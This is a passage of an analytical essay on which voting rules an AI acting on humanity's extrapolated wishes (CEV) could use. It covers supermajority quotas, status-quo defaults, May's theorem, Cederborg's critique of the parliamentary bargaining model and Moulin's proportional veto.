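An AI would have to estimate all this from models of people, and language models have tended to make populations look too uniform. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which covers five countries, contrasts people's varied preferences with models' similar default answers. Nguyen and colleagues used 35 models, most of them now old, to simulate populations rating the everyday statements. Many of the simulated populations were close to unanimous where real people were not. For example, 86 percent of the people asked agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, compared with 95 percent of a population simulated by GPT-3.5. Under a 90 percent quota, the simulated population would reach a verdict and the real one would not. The researchers could catch this error by comparing the simulations with real people's answers, but no such answers exist for extrapolated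 wishes.

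## Whom does a high threshold protect?

People seldom agree enough to meet a high quota, which is why its defenders favor it. If an AI needs 90 people in 100 to agree before it acts, any 11 can stop it from doing something they would hate. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave this argument its standard form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which quota a person would choose for a long series of decisions without knowing which side of each one they would be on.

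A person choosing a voting rule weighs two costs. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to that person. They fall as the quota rises and reach zero at unanimity, where anyone can veto a decision that would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. Unanimity makes everyone's consent essential, so each person can hold out for most of the gains, whereas a lower quota lets the others replace someone who demands too much.

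The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs. When a group could take away people's basic rights, external costs stay high until nearly everyone must agree, so Buchanan and Tullock recommend near-unanimity. Their everyday example is a town where rezoning a plot of land requires almost all the neighbours to agree.

### Does bargaining survive when an AI computes the wishes?

Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains that bargaining is costly because people hide what they would accept. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the people nearby 50 in total, and a filter would cost the owner 30. Any payment between 30 and 50 leaves everybody better off. But the owner may claim to need 49 while the residents offer 31, and the two sides can waste more than the 20 they are arguing over. An AI that models their minds knows both true figures, so it can skip the bargaining.

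*The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always support unanimity. CEV therefore seems to remove the only reason Buchanan and Tullock accept for a lower quota.

However, their unanimity rule relies on compensation. If the AI asks only whether to fit the filter, the owner objects and the smoke stays. The AI has to look for packages that include a payment, and then choose one. Everyone prefers the filter with a payment of 31 or 49 to the smoke, but the two sides disagree about which payment is better. Some people, such as a penniless resident whom the smoke is killing, have nothing to offer. Other objections can't be settled with money, such as that of the woman who thinks a good life needs an end.

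People may also sincerely oppose a change they like because of what it would lead to. In 1987, Laing and Slotznick confirmed in experiments that this happens under supermajority rules. In the running example, an AI with a quota of 61 moves from Z to Y and then to X. The 30 people who put Y first want the first step, but they like X less than Z. If they know the second step is coming, they oppose the first, which then has only 40 supporters. Extrapolated people would presumably know what the AI would do next, so extrapolation could make such blocking more common.

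Computing people's wishes therefore removes the haggling but not the loss when sincere objectors block a good plan. The costs in this table are invented:

| Quota | Harm from others' decisions | Haggling | Good plans blocked by sincere objectors | Total | Total without haggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 47 | 42 |
| 76 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 38 | 23 |
| 90 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 48 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 60 | 260 | 60 |

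Of these four quotas, 76 is best with haggling and 90 is best without it. Unanimity would be best only if sincere objectors blocked far fewer good plans. This somewhat supports a higher quota than a human assembly would choose, especially for a population as varied as humanity. Buchanan and Tullock thought that divided communities had good reason to fear any quota below near-unanimity, but that the bargaining it requires would take them too much time and effort.

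The trade-off doesn't always favour a supermajority. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that the total can be lowest at one of the extremes, either unanimity or no collective action at all. This happens if each extra person whose consent the rule requires reduces external costs by more than the one before and is easier to persuade. If the two costs offset each other exactly, every quota is equally good.

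### The default decides who benefits

A veto protects people from what the group does, but not from what happens if it does nothing. Buchanan and Tullock say that full protection from other people would require unanimity for private actions as well as public ones. If an AI needs unanimous support before it makes a factory filter its smoke, the owner can block the filter, and residents who object to the smoke cannot stop it.

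The philosopher Brian Barry complained in 1965 that the status quo couldn't win the required majority either. Goodin and List quote him alongside the political scientist Douglas Rae, who argued in 1975 that there is no such thing as not deciding. Rae challenged readers to find a way of postponing a decision on the legality of abortion that they could explain to a pregnant woman, for whom the existing law would decide the matter in the meantime.

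A rule can favour one side even if it sets the same standard for everybody. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, every candidate needed votes from more than half of all registered voters. Turnout was low, so many seats stayed empty, which helped the Communist Party and the old ruling elite.

In the running example, who benefits from a quota of 76 depends on where people start:

| Default | Result | People with their first choice | People with their worst choice of X, Y and Z | Largest group that prefers one other future |
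|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X stays | 40 | 30 | 60, who prefer Z |
| Y | Y stays | 30 | 30 | 70, who prefer X |
| Z | Z stays | 30 | 40 | 70, who prefer Y |
| W | AI leaves W | depends on its first move | depends on its first move | depends on its first move |

Each of the three groups is large enough to block a change. But if X is the default, the 30 people who like X least gain nothing from this power, because they want to move away from X. The same quota would protect them very well if Y were the default.

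### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May described this bias precisely in 1952. He considered votes between two options and asked for a rule with these properties:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It is neutral between the options, so if everyone switched their vote, the result would switch too.
- It is positively responsive. A vote that changes in an option's favour never hurts that option, and if the result was a tie, the change makes that option win.

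May proved that only simple majority rule has all of them. Suppose 100 people vote and none abstains. If they split 50 to 50 and everybody switches sides, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must also stay the same, which is possible only if it is a tie. If one person then changes their vote, responsiveness makes the side with 51 win. Further votes for that side can't reverse its victory, so the larger side always wins.

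At a quota of 76, a proposal fails with 60 supporters but the default survives with 60, so the rule is not neutral. If the designers instead called both results ties, the rule would be neutral but not responsive, because a 61st supporter would change nothing. This second version sounds closer to CEV, in which the AI has no view on matters where people's wishes fail to cohere. But people still have to live with the default when the AI has no view.

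The smaller the minority that can preserve the default, the larger the majority needed to remove it. Goodin and List prove that if a rule allows ties only when the votes are equal, then in a group of 100, the number of people needed to block a change and the number needed to block the default must add up to at least 100. If any 25 people can preserve the default, removing it takes at least 75.

### Would shifting majorities protect people better?

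The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority best, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose you must choose a quota without knowing what you will want or what the default will be, and you care only about the worst that could happen to you. The worst case is the future you like least among those that no group that includes you and meets the quota would agree to replace. Raising the quota can never improve this worst case, because any group that meets the higher quota also meets the lower one.

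Here are the worst cases for the three groups in the running example:

| Quota | The 40 who rank them XYZ | The 30 who rank them YZX | The 30 who rank them ZXY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X, their first choice | Y, their first choice | Z, their first choice |
| 61 | X, their first choice | X, their third choice | X, their second choice |
| 71 or more | Z, their third choice | X, their third choice | Y, their third choice |

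A quota of 61 protects only the largest group. The two smaller groups have 60 people between them, so they can no longer change anything without the group of 40, which can still partner with either of them. A modest increase in the quota can therefore hurt the smallest minorities most.

At a quota of 51, everyone can help to overturn any future except their favourite, but other people can overturn that one too. The table therefore shows which futures people could escape but doesn't predict which one they would get. McGann sees this instability as a protection, because a group shut out by the other two can offer one of them better terms. A sensible majority therefore tries not to make enemies. He points to the Netherlands and Sweden, where parliaments decide by simple majority and politics is fairly consensual. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar effect in *Simple Majority Voting*. A minority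 that cares enough about an issue can win over part of the majority by trading its votes on other issues.

This protection requires further votes and the freedom to make deals. An AI that computes people's wishes once and then builds one of the futures offers neither. It would eliminate the holdouts that make unanimity hard to reach, but also the bargaining that restrains majorities. It could replace some of that bargaining by comparing whole packages of decisions, as it had to do to save the ten woods. McGann's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people can revisit, and weak for a permanent choice between futures.

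He also warns that the effects of a default may change over time. A law about personal data has different effects once computers are powerful, even if its wording stays the same. A high quota can then force a later generation to keep an arrangement whose effects neither generation chose. An AI told to leave some matter alone for a thousand years could have the same problem.

### When does a default deserve its advantage?

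A bias towards the default may still be justified. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues, in reply to May's theorem, that a non-neutral rule only needs a reason. For example, someone who tends to overeat may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than not to.

Goodin and List suggest looking for such a reason by first asking whether any group smaller than a majority should have a veto. If there are no lasting factions, they see no need for one, and majority rule gives each person the best chance of being on the winning side. A veto makes more sense for a cohesive minority with strong interests that the majority might ignore. The designers must then ask whether one option deserves an advantage. In criminal trials, acquittal does, because convicting an innocent person is especially bad. Civil trials normally give neither side an advantage.

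When neither option deserves an advantage but mistakes matter, Goodin and List would hold both to the same high standard. They imagine a mild drug for a mild complaint. The state would approve it if it were 90 percent certain that the drug worked, and ban it if it were 90 percent certain that the drug did more harm than good. Otherwise, people could buy it without official approval. This rule resembles Arbital's treatment of pizza toppings, and it works because leaving the question open does no serious harm.

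Another procedure could settle questions that can't remain open. When an appeal court splits evenly, for example, the lower court's ruling usually stands. In a federation, local governments could settle whatever the central government can't. This favours a way of deciding instead of a particular outcome, which is easier to defend when nobody knows in advance which outcome that procedure will produce.

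Goodin and List also treat votes as evidence about which answer is correct, but this gives little support for a high percentage threshold. Suppose each voter is independently right 60 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Their formula implies that a lead of 8 votes is enough to be 95 percent sure that the majority is right, whatever the size of the group. A vote of 54 to 46 is therefore as convincing as a lead of 8 among eight billion. Real people's mistakes are not independent, especially if one AI has estimated all their wishes, but even a unanimous vote doesn't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

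### A quota from unequal harms

A better reason for a high quota is that acting wrongly may do more harm than failing to act. Suppose each supporter gains 1 from an action and each objector loses *k*. If *p* is the share of supporters among the people who care, their average gain is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is more than *k*/(*k* + 1).

If objectors lose three times what supporters gain, the AI should act only when more than 75 percent support the action. If they lose 99 times as much, it should act only with more than 99 percent. In the ten towns, the loss of a wood was 10 times as large as the gain from a load of timber, so the formula requires more than ten elevenths. Among 100 people that means at least 91, but each felling had only 90 supporters.

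The formula also gives the largest ratio of loss to gain that a threshold allows. Acting with exactly 95 percent support means assuming that each objector loses at most 19 times what a supporter gains. A unanimity rule implies that no finite gain to others could justify one person's loss.

Applying the formula requires comparing gains and losses across people, which a head count seemed to avoid. Buchanan and Tullock try to avoid it by having each person compare their own gains from the decisions they win with their own losses from the decisions they lose. This works for people who expect to win some decisions and lose others. Someone with unusual wishes may expect to lose nearly every time, and the average then gives them no reason to accept the quota.

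The harms also differ from one decision to the next, so a single quota would be too high for pizza toppings or too low for changes to people's minds.

### Is "no" the safer answer?

Yudkowsky wanted "no" to need less agreement than "yes". The formula gives the same result when *k* is greater than 1, but sometimes inaction does more harm. Suppose the AI could end a disease that harms each supporter three times as much as the intervention would harm each objector. Then *k* is 1/3, and the AI should act if more than 25 percent support it. In a group of 100 with a quota of 76, any 25 people could block the cure. If the harm to each objector counts as one unit, blocking it would spare the objectors 25 units of harm and leave the other 75 people with 225.

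One of Yudkowsky's reasons for caution is that extrapolated wishes are uncertain. Suppose one in ten of the people counted on each side actually belongs on the other. If the AI estimates 80 percent support, the true figure is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74 percent. The estimated support therefore has to meet a different threshold from the true support:

| Objector's loss for each 1 a supporter gains | True support needed: more than | Estimated support needed: more than |
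|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 18.75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 81.25% |
| 9 | 90% | no estimate is enough |
| 99 | 99% | no estimate is enough |

Symmetric errors pull every estimate of agreement towards an even split, which favours "no" only when acting is more dangerous than not acting. In that case, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, until even apparent unanimity isn't enough to justify acting. When inaction would do more harm, the same uncertainty lowers the threshold for acting.

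Irreversibility is often a better reason to wait. If an AI can still act next year, refusing today delays the action by only a year, whereas the effects of a mistaken action may last forever. But the delay also does irreversible harm to people who die of the disease during that year.

"No" can also mean either that the AI refrains from doing something itself or that it stops people from doing something, such as destroying cheesecakes. Only the second interferes with people. If a small group can demand such interference, the burden falls on everybody who wants to do the forbidden thing. The rule's low threshold suits a ban on something that benefits a few people slightly and threatens others with disaster, but not a ban on whatever a small group dislikes.

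Yudkowsky also wrote that as long as the programmers can still say no, saying no leaves humanity no worse off than before. But he warned in the same paper that somebody else was likely to build an AI that would destroy everyone. If he was right about that, the default was close to W, and refusing to act was one of the most dangerous choices.

### Harms that a quota does not reach

In the cases so far, the AI counts the wishes of everyone who stands to lose. Yudkowsky worried about a case in which it would not count the victims' wishes. If only 20 percent of people turn out to be kind on reflection, the other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power use it however they liked, even to create innocent minds and torture them, and the 80 percent would lose nothing under this rule.

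This rule would pass under a quota of 76 but not under a quota of 81. But if the default already permits such cruelty, a ban would also need 81 supporters. Letting 20 percent impose the ban would solve this case, but it would also let any other 20 percent impose bans.

The 80 percent could also vote to count only themselves from then on, or to change the extrapolation so that the others grow up selfish too. Either change could make all later votes unanimous. A high quota would therefore have to cover changes to who is counted and how they are extrapolated, as well as choices between futures.

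Yudkowsky's example of a "95% majority" shows the opposite danger. He was discussing infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated each mind in isolation, some might not want what others would call rescue. An infant's present mind contains no plan to become an adult, so the AI might develop it into something unlike any human being. If 95 percent wanted infants to grow up as people do now, unanimity would let the infants' extrapolated wishes prevent it, which would not clearly protect them.

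He did not claim to know the right answer and accepted that he might turn out to be among the 5 percent who reject any interference without consent. He favored starting with a collective decision because the collective could later choose to give everyone full control over their own lives. If the AI gave everyone that control from the start, no collective decision could correct a mistake about how individuals should affect one another.

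Arbital's 90 percent, who would permit cruelty to artificial people, are harder to stop. Only a quota above 90 percent would let the other 10 percent block a new permission. Measuring how strongly people care wouldn't help, because Arbital supposes that the 90 percent's enjoyment of their power would outweigh even a strong objection from the rest.

The formula for unequal harms also fails if it counts only the people who have a vote. Suppose 90 voters gain 1 each from the permission and 10 lose 3 each, for a net gain of 60. If 50 artificial people who have no vote lose 20 each, the true total is a net loss of 940. To count that loss, the designers must decide that artificial people matter whether or not the voters think so.

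### Why not write in a bill of rights?

A reader troubled by these passages questioned Yudkowsky, who agreed that his proposal did not rule out such outcomes but still refused to add a bill of rights. He argued that an AI can find a list of inalienable rights only in people's minds, so programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own view on everybody else.

He tested this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity rather than write in the principles that seemed obvious to them, so he thought he should do the same. He also expected to make mistakes himself, and said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

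He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights for the system that replaced the first one. Until then, he would allow only a check by the programmers or by someone he called the Last Judge, who could look at the result and stop the AI but not change its course.

The argument about al-Qaeda is a good reason to distrust a long or detailed list, but it is weaker against a ban on torture, since people who disagree about most things might still want their enemies to adopt one. His estimate of three mistakes in ten doesn't settle the matter. If the other seven rights are correct, the list does more good than harm on average as long as a mistaken right does less than 7/3 times the harm that a correct one prevents. A mistake that nobody can repeal might easily do more harm than that, but the torture of created minds might also do more harm than that.

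Even without a bill of rights, the programmers' values still influence the AI, because the programmers choose the quota, the default and the list of people who count. Any of these choices can determine whether the 80 percent get what they want. The Last Judge can reject a cruel result, but the default then applies to everyone.

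## Can minorities be protected without a veto for everyone?

A veto protects the person who holds it, but it also gives them power over everybody else. Suppose 99 people in 100 have a disease, and the AI may cure it only if all 100 prefer the result to the present. The hundredth person is healthy and earns a little by selling medicine. An AI that knows his wishes can offer him slightly more than the lost income, without any bargaining. Now suppose he hates the others and wants them ill. He would then really need much more compensation to prefer the cure, and the AI couldn't reduce that amount by knowing his wishes. The more he enjoys the others' suffering, the more they must give up for the cure.

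### Bargaining as if a random person might decide

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary model" for someone torn between several moral theories, and Arbital applies it to disagreements between people. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. Although the votes are actually counted, the delegates must negotiate as if a random draw will settle the vote, giving one vote in 100 a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome.

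The pretence that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote is meant to protect minorities. Without it, 51 delegates who agree with one another could ignore the other 49. The pretence gives the 51 a reason to compromise, even though no one has a veto, because they seem to face a 49 percent chance of getting the minority's favourite outcome.

Thomas Cederborg showed in 2023 how this can go wrong, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagined a few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Here is a small version with one fanatic among 100 people. The numbers are invented, and each column has its own scale:

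| Outcome | Value to each of the other 99 | Value to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven for the 99 | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for the 99 | −5 | 5 |
| Hell for the 99 | −1,000 | 100 |
| No deal: 99% Heaven, 1% Hell | −9.01 | 1 |

Without a deal, the fanatic's delegate votes for Hell, since that seems to give Hell a 1 percent chance. The other delegates have to treat that chance as real, and for them it outweighs the 99 percent chance of Heaven. Both sides therefore do better by agreeing on the lesser punishment. All 100 delegates vote for it and the AI carries it out, although 99 people in 100 prefer Heaven and the fanatic could never have won the vote.

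The numbers don't fix the exact deal. The 99 would rather offer something milder that is worth just over 1 to the fanatic, and a good negotiator might get it. But the range of deals they would accept depends on how bad the threat is:

| Value of Hell to each of the 99 | Value of no deal to each of the 99 |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 |

A person who wants to do more harm can extract more concessions. The fanatics in Cederborg's example get almost anything they demand, because a superintelligence can always think of something far worse than what they demand.

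Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. His example was the second row of the table, where 1 percent of people want Hell for everybody else and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, a random dictator is then slightly worse in expectation than getting nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid one. He called this "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

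In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one reader doubted that this would matter in practice. True fanatics are rare, and the reader guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture on reflection. Minds designed for happiness might also be able to feel as much pleasure as pain. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, no deal would still be worth 0.98 to each of the 99, and the fanatic could extract almost nothing. Rarity is a weaker defence, because a lone fanatic among eight billion people could still extract a lot if Hell were about eight billion times as bad as Heaven is good. Rarity therefore helps only if suffering has some limit below that.

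Cederborg replied that the model gives extra influence to whoever most wants to hurt others, whatever population the AI serves. Another reader suggested a case in which five people, one of them a sadist, bargain over cake and spanking. If cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −10, having no deal is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of them. They would give the sadist all the cake to avoid that outcome. The example doesn't depend on religion or astronomical numbers.

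### Cederborg's remedy

Cederborg argues that the problem arises because the AI adopts wishes about a person that the person cannot influence. He proposes that the AI ignore any wish about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatic's wish for Hell meets neither condition, so his delegate has nothing to threaten the others with.

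In January 2025 he extended the argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He points out that dropping the random decider lets any solid majority do as it likes. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent. Any rule that picks an option that beats every other by majority will then pick hurting them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would not risk a civil war over this, but with a superintelligence on its side it runs no risk.

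Adding up wishes works no better if the AI first rescales everyone's ratings to have the same variance. Cederborg's Bob wants one exact future and finds all the others equally bad. With *N* possible futures, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √*N* points above the rest, while somebody who likes half the futures and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 points between the halves. Bob outweighs eight billion such people once *N* passes about 2.6 × 10²⁰, and 68 independent yes-or-no choices are enough to produce that many futures.

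Cederborg then argues that every AI that does what a group wants must share the flaw. In the example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he didn't like it, everyone cares equally, and nobody has any view about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, so it can't also give him a real say over wishes about himself, which would require leaving him alone.

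This argument works against majority rule and any quota up to 99 in 100. It works against unanimity only by definition. An AI that needs everyone's agreement leaves Dave alone, and Cederborg would say that such an AI isn't doing what the group wants. He rejects a version limited to changes that make nobody worse off, because among billions of people somebody will object to anything. He also claims that a person without this kind of say has no reason to expect the AI to help rather than harm them. That goes too far, because if most people wish others well on reflection, the person has a reason to expect help, though this is a poor safeguard for anyone whom most people dislike.

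The remedy also has gaps. As first worded, it allows kindness that the recipient doesn't want. If the others want Dave to stop for the sake of his joints, their wish counts because it expresses concern for his well-being, whether or not he approves. It is also unclear how the remedy treats a wish that concerns two people. A wish to lock Fred up so that he can't kill Steve is good for Steve, but Fred would not approve of it.

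Shared matters are the hardest test for the remedy. The people who wanted timber from Town 1's wood had no wishes about the residents of Town 1, so the remedy would let them have it. It also wouldn't stop somebody who wants to turn the Earth into paperclips and has no wishes about its inhabitants. Yudkowsky writes in his note that an agent whose plans merely happen to be terrible for everyone else has the same bargaining power as one who hates them.

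If the designers treated a wish as being about everyone it affects, they would close this gap but bring back the universal veto, because wishes about the climate, the law or land use affect nearly everybody and would need their approval. On the narrower reading, the condition protects people in their personal affairs, where it can still conflict with unanimity, as in Sen's paradox. Either way, the AI needs another rule for what people share. Cederborg calls the condition necessary but far from sufficient.

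### The proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed such a rule in 1981. Under the proportional veto, a group with a given share of the people can strike out roughly that share of the options. Suppose 100 people face four new futures:

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | C | D | B |
| 40 | B | C | D | A |

A majority picks A, which is the worst future for 40 people. Unanimity excludes only D, which everyone ranks below C, and does not rank A, B and C against each other. A quota of 76 gives the same result as unanimity. Under the proportional veto, the 60 can strike two futures and the 40 can strike one. The 60 strike B and D and the 40 strike A, which leaves C, everybody's second choice.

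Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the formula. With *m* options and *n* people, a group of *k* people can strike

⌈*m* × *k*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number". For the 60, 4 × 60/100 is 2.4, which rounds up to 3, less 1 makes 2. For the 40, 1.6 rounds up to 2, less 1 makes 1. Put another way, striking *j* options takes more than *j*/*m* of the people. The "more than" matters: if exactly half the people could strike one of two options, two opposed halves would leave nothing.

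Any group of people blocks an option if every member prefers all the options in some set to it, and the group is large enough to veto everything outside that set. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that this core is never empty, and it never contains an option if everyone prefers some other option to it.

The core may contain several options, so Ianovski and Kondratev add a way to choose between them, called veto by consumption. Each option is treated as an equal portion of food. Everyone eats at the same speed, starting with the option they like least and moving up their ranking as portions run out. The last portion to disappear wins. In the example, the 60 start on B and the 40 on A, then both groups move to D. Nobody starts on C until the other three are gone, so C wins.

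The same picture explains why at least one option always survives. Suppose a group of *k* people could block the last option eaten. Until that option is gone, they eat only it or options they like less, all of which the group could strike. Together they eat *k* × *m*/*n* portions, but the group can strike fewer options than that. They would run out of food before the end, which is impossible, so no group can block the last option.

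C isn't obviously the right answer, because sixty people prefer A to it and the rule doesn't account for how much they care. Ianovski and Kondratev discuss a similar 60–40 split and conclude that the right choice depends on what the group is choosing. A president whom 60 percent of the public would rather not have may get little done, but a peace settlement that 40 percent find intolerable is unlikely to end the fighting. A permanent choice of future seems closer to the peace settlement.

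### Who writes the list?

Since people strike a share of the options, the result depends on which options are listed. In the running example, X, Y and Z all survive when W, the paperclips, is on the list. Without W, only X survives, even though nobody wanted W. The 70 people who prefer X to Y can strike two options in either case, which is enough to leave only X when W is absent but not when it is listed. The proportional veto therefore violates independence, as the Borda count does.

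Somebody who controls the list of options can exploit this. Suppose A's supporters add a slightly flawed copy of A, which everyone ranks directly below A. With five options, the 40 can still strike only one, so A survives alongside C. If A's supporters add two flawed copies, the 60 can strike B, C and D, while the 40 can strike only two of the three versions of A, so A wins outright.

Unequal weights, which *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows, can fix this. A group can then strike options up to its share of the total weight. If the three versions of A share the weight of one future, C wins again. But the AI must decide what counts as a copy, and other weightings give other winners. For example, if each of the original four futures is weighted by its share of first choices, A has 0.6, B has 0.4 and the others have none. The 60 can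 then strike everything except A, so A wins.

An AI that can invent endless possible futures needs this kind of weighting. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, study the problem for statements that a language model writes to express a group's common ground. They weight each statement by how likely the model is to produce it. If the model produces neutral summaries 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time, even a small minority can block the insults. With infinitely many options, the exact core can be empty, for instance if everyone prefers each option to the one before it. Slightly reducing every group's veto power guarantees that at least one option survives.

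An experiment tested the idea on 100 simulated people and 100 statements per topic. It measured how much every group's veto power had to be cut before no group could block the chosen statement. The voting methods used data from only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. On abortion, veto by consumption needed an average cut of 0.08 percentage points. Picking the statement with the most first choices needed 8.65, more than picking at random. A statement written by a language model with no information about the voters needed 1.03, but 27.75 when the voters were all conservatives. A language model also played the voters, so the results are evidence about the methods, not about how much real people agree. They do suggest that an AI should work out where people agree from their wishes instead of relying on its own sense of a fair compromise.

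### How does it compare with a quota?

For 100 people and four options, the rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Who can block | What they can block | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 76 | any 25 people | any move away from the default | the default stays |
| Unanimity | any one person | any move away from the default | the default stays |
| Proportional veto | any 26 people | one option, even the present state of things (two options for 51 people, three for 76) | the AI chooses from what is left |

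Blocking takes almost the same number of people under a quota of 76 as under the proportional veto, but the effect is different. If people already live in A, a quota of 76 keeps them there, while the proportional veto lets the 40 who like A least strike it. The proportional veto therefore avoids the objection that high quotas favour whoever likes the default, provided that the status quo is on the list like any other option.

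The proportional veto also excludes everything that the safe quota excludes. With four options, the safe quota is 76 people, and 76 people can strike three options, so no option survives if that many people prefer another to it. But the veto gives the AI a chosen option rather than a set of points on which people agree. When the AI picks C over A against the wishes of 60 people, it settles a dispute that Arbital's version of CEV would leave alone.

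Someone who hates everyone else gains little. With 1,000 futures and 100 people, he can strike the nine futures he hates most, while the other 99 people can together strike 989. He has no chance of imposing his favourite, so the others have no reason to offer him concessions.

Protecting minorities with a proportional veto can make the result worse for people on average. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) treats people and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a person the farther it is from them. No rule that uses only rankings, and doesn't use chance, can guarantee that the total distance from people to the chosen option is less than three times the lowest possible. Weighting options by how many people rank them first achieves that limit. Under the proportional veto, the total can be as high as 2*m* − 1 times the lowest possible for *m* options, which is 7 times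 for four options and 199 times for 100.

Small groups also get little protection. With four options, 25 people or fewer can strike nothing. A longer list lets them strike some options, but it may also contain more versions of whatever they fear. In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin study what a procedure can guarantee one person when everyone else opposes them. With three people and six options, each person can strike one option, and one of the remaining three can be drawn at random. At worst, a person then has equal chances of getting their second-, third- and fourth-worst options. The best version of picking a person at random to decide guarantees everyone a one-third chance of their favourite, but at worst it also leaves them a one-third chance of their least favourite.

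When there are at least as many people as options, no procedure that treats all people and all options alike can guarantee an individual more than an equal chance of every option. For eight billion people and any manageable list of options, that is very little protection. It would not save Dave if the only options were to change him or leave him alone, because he is one person in 100 and could strike neither.
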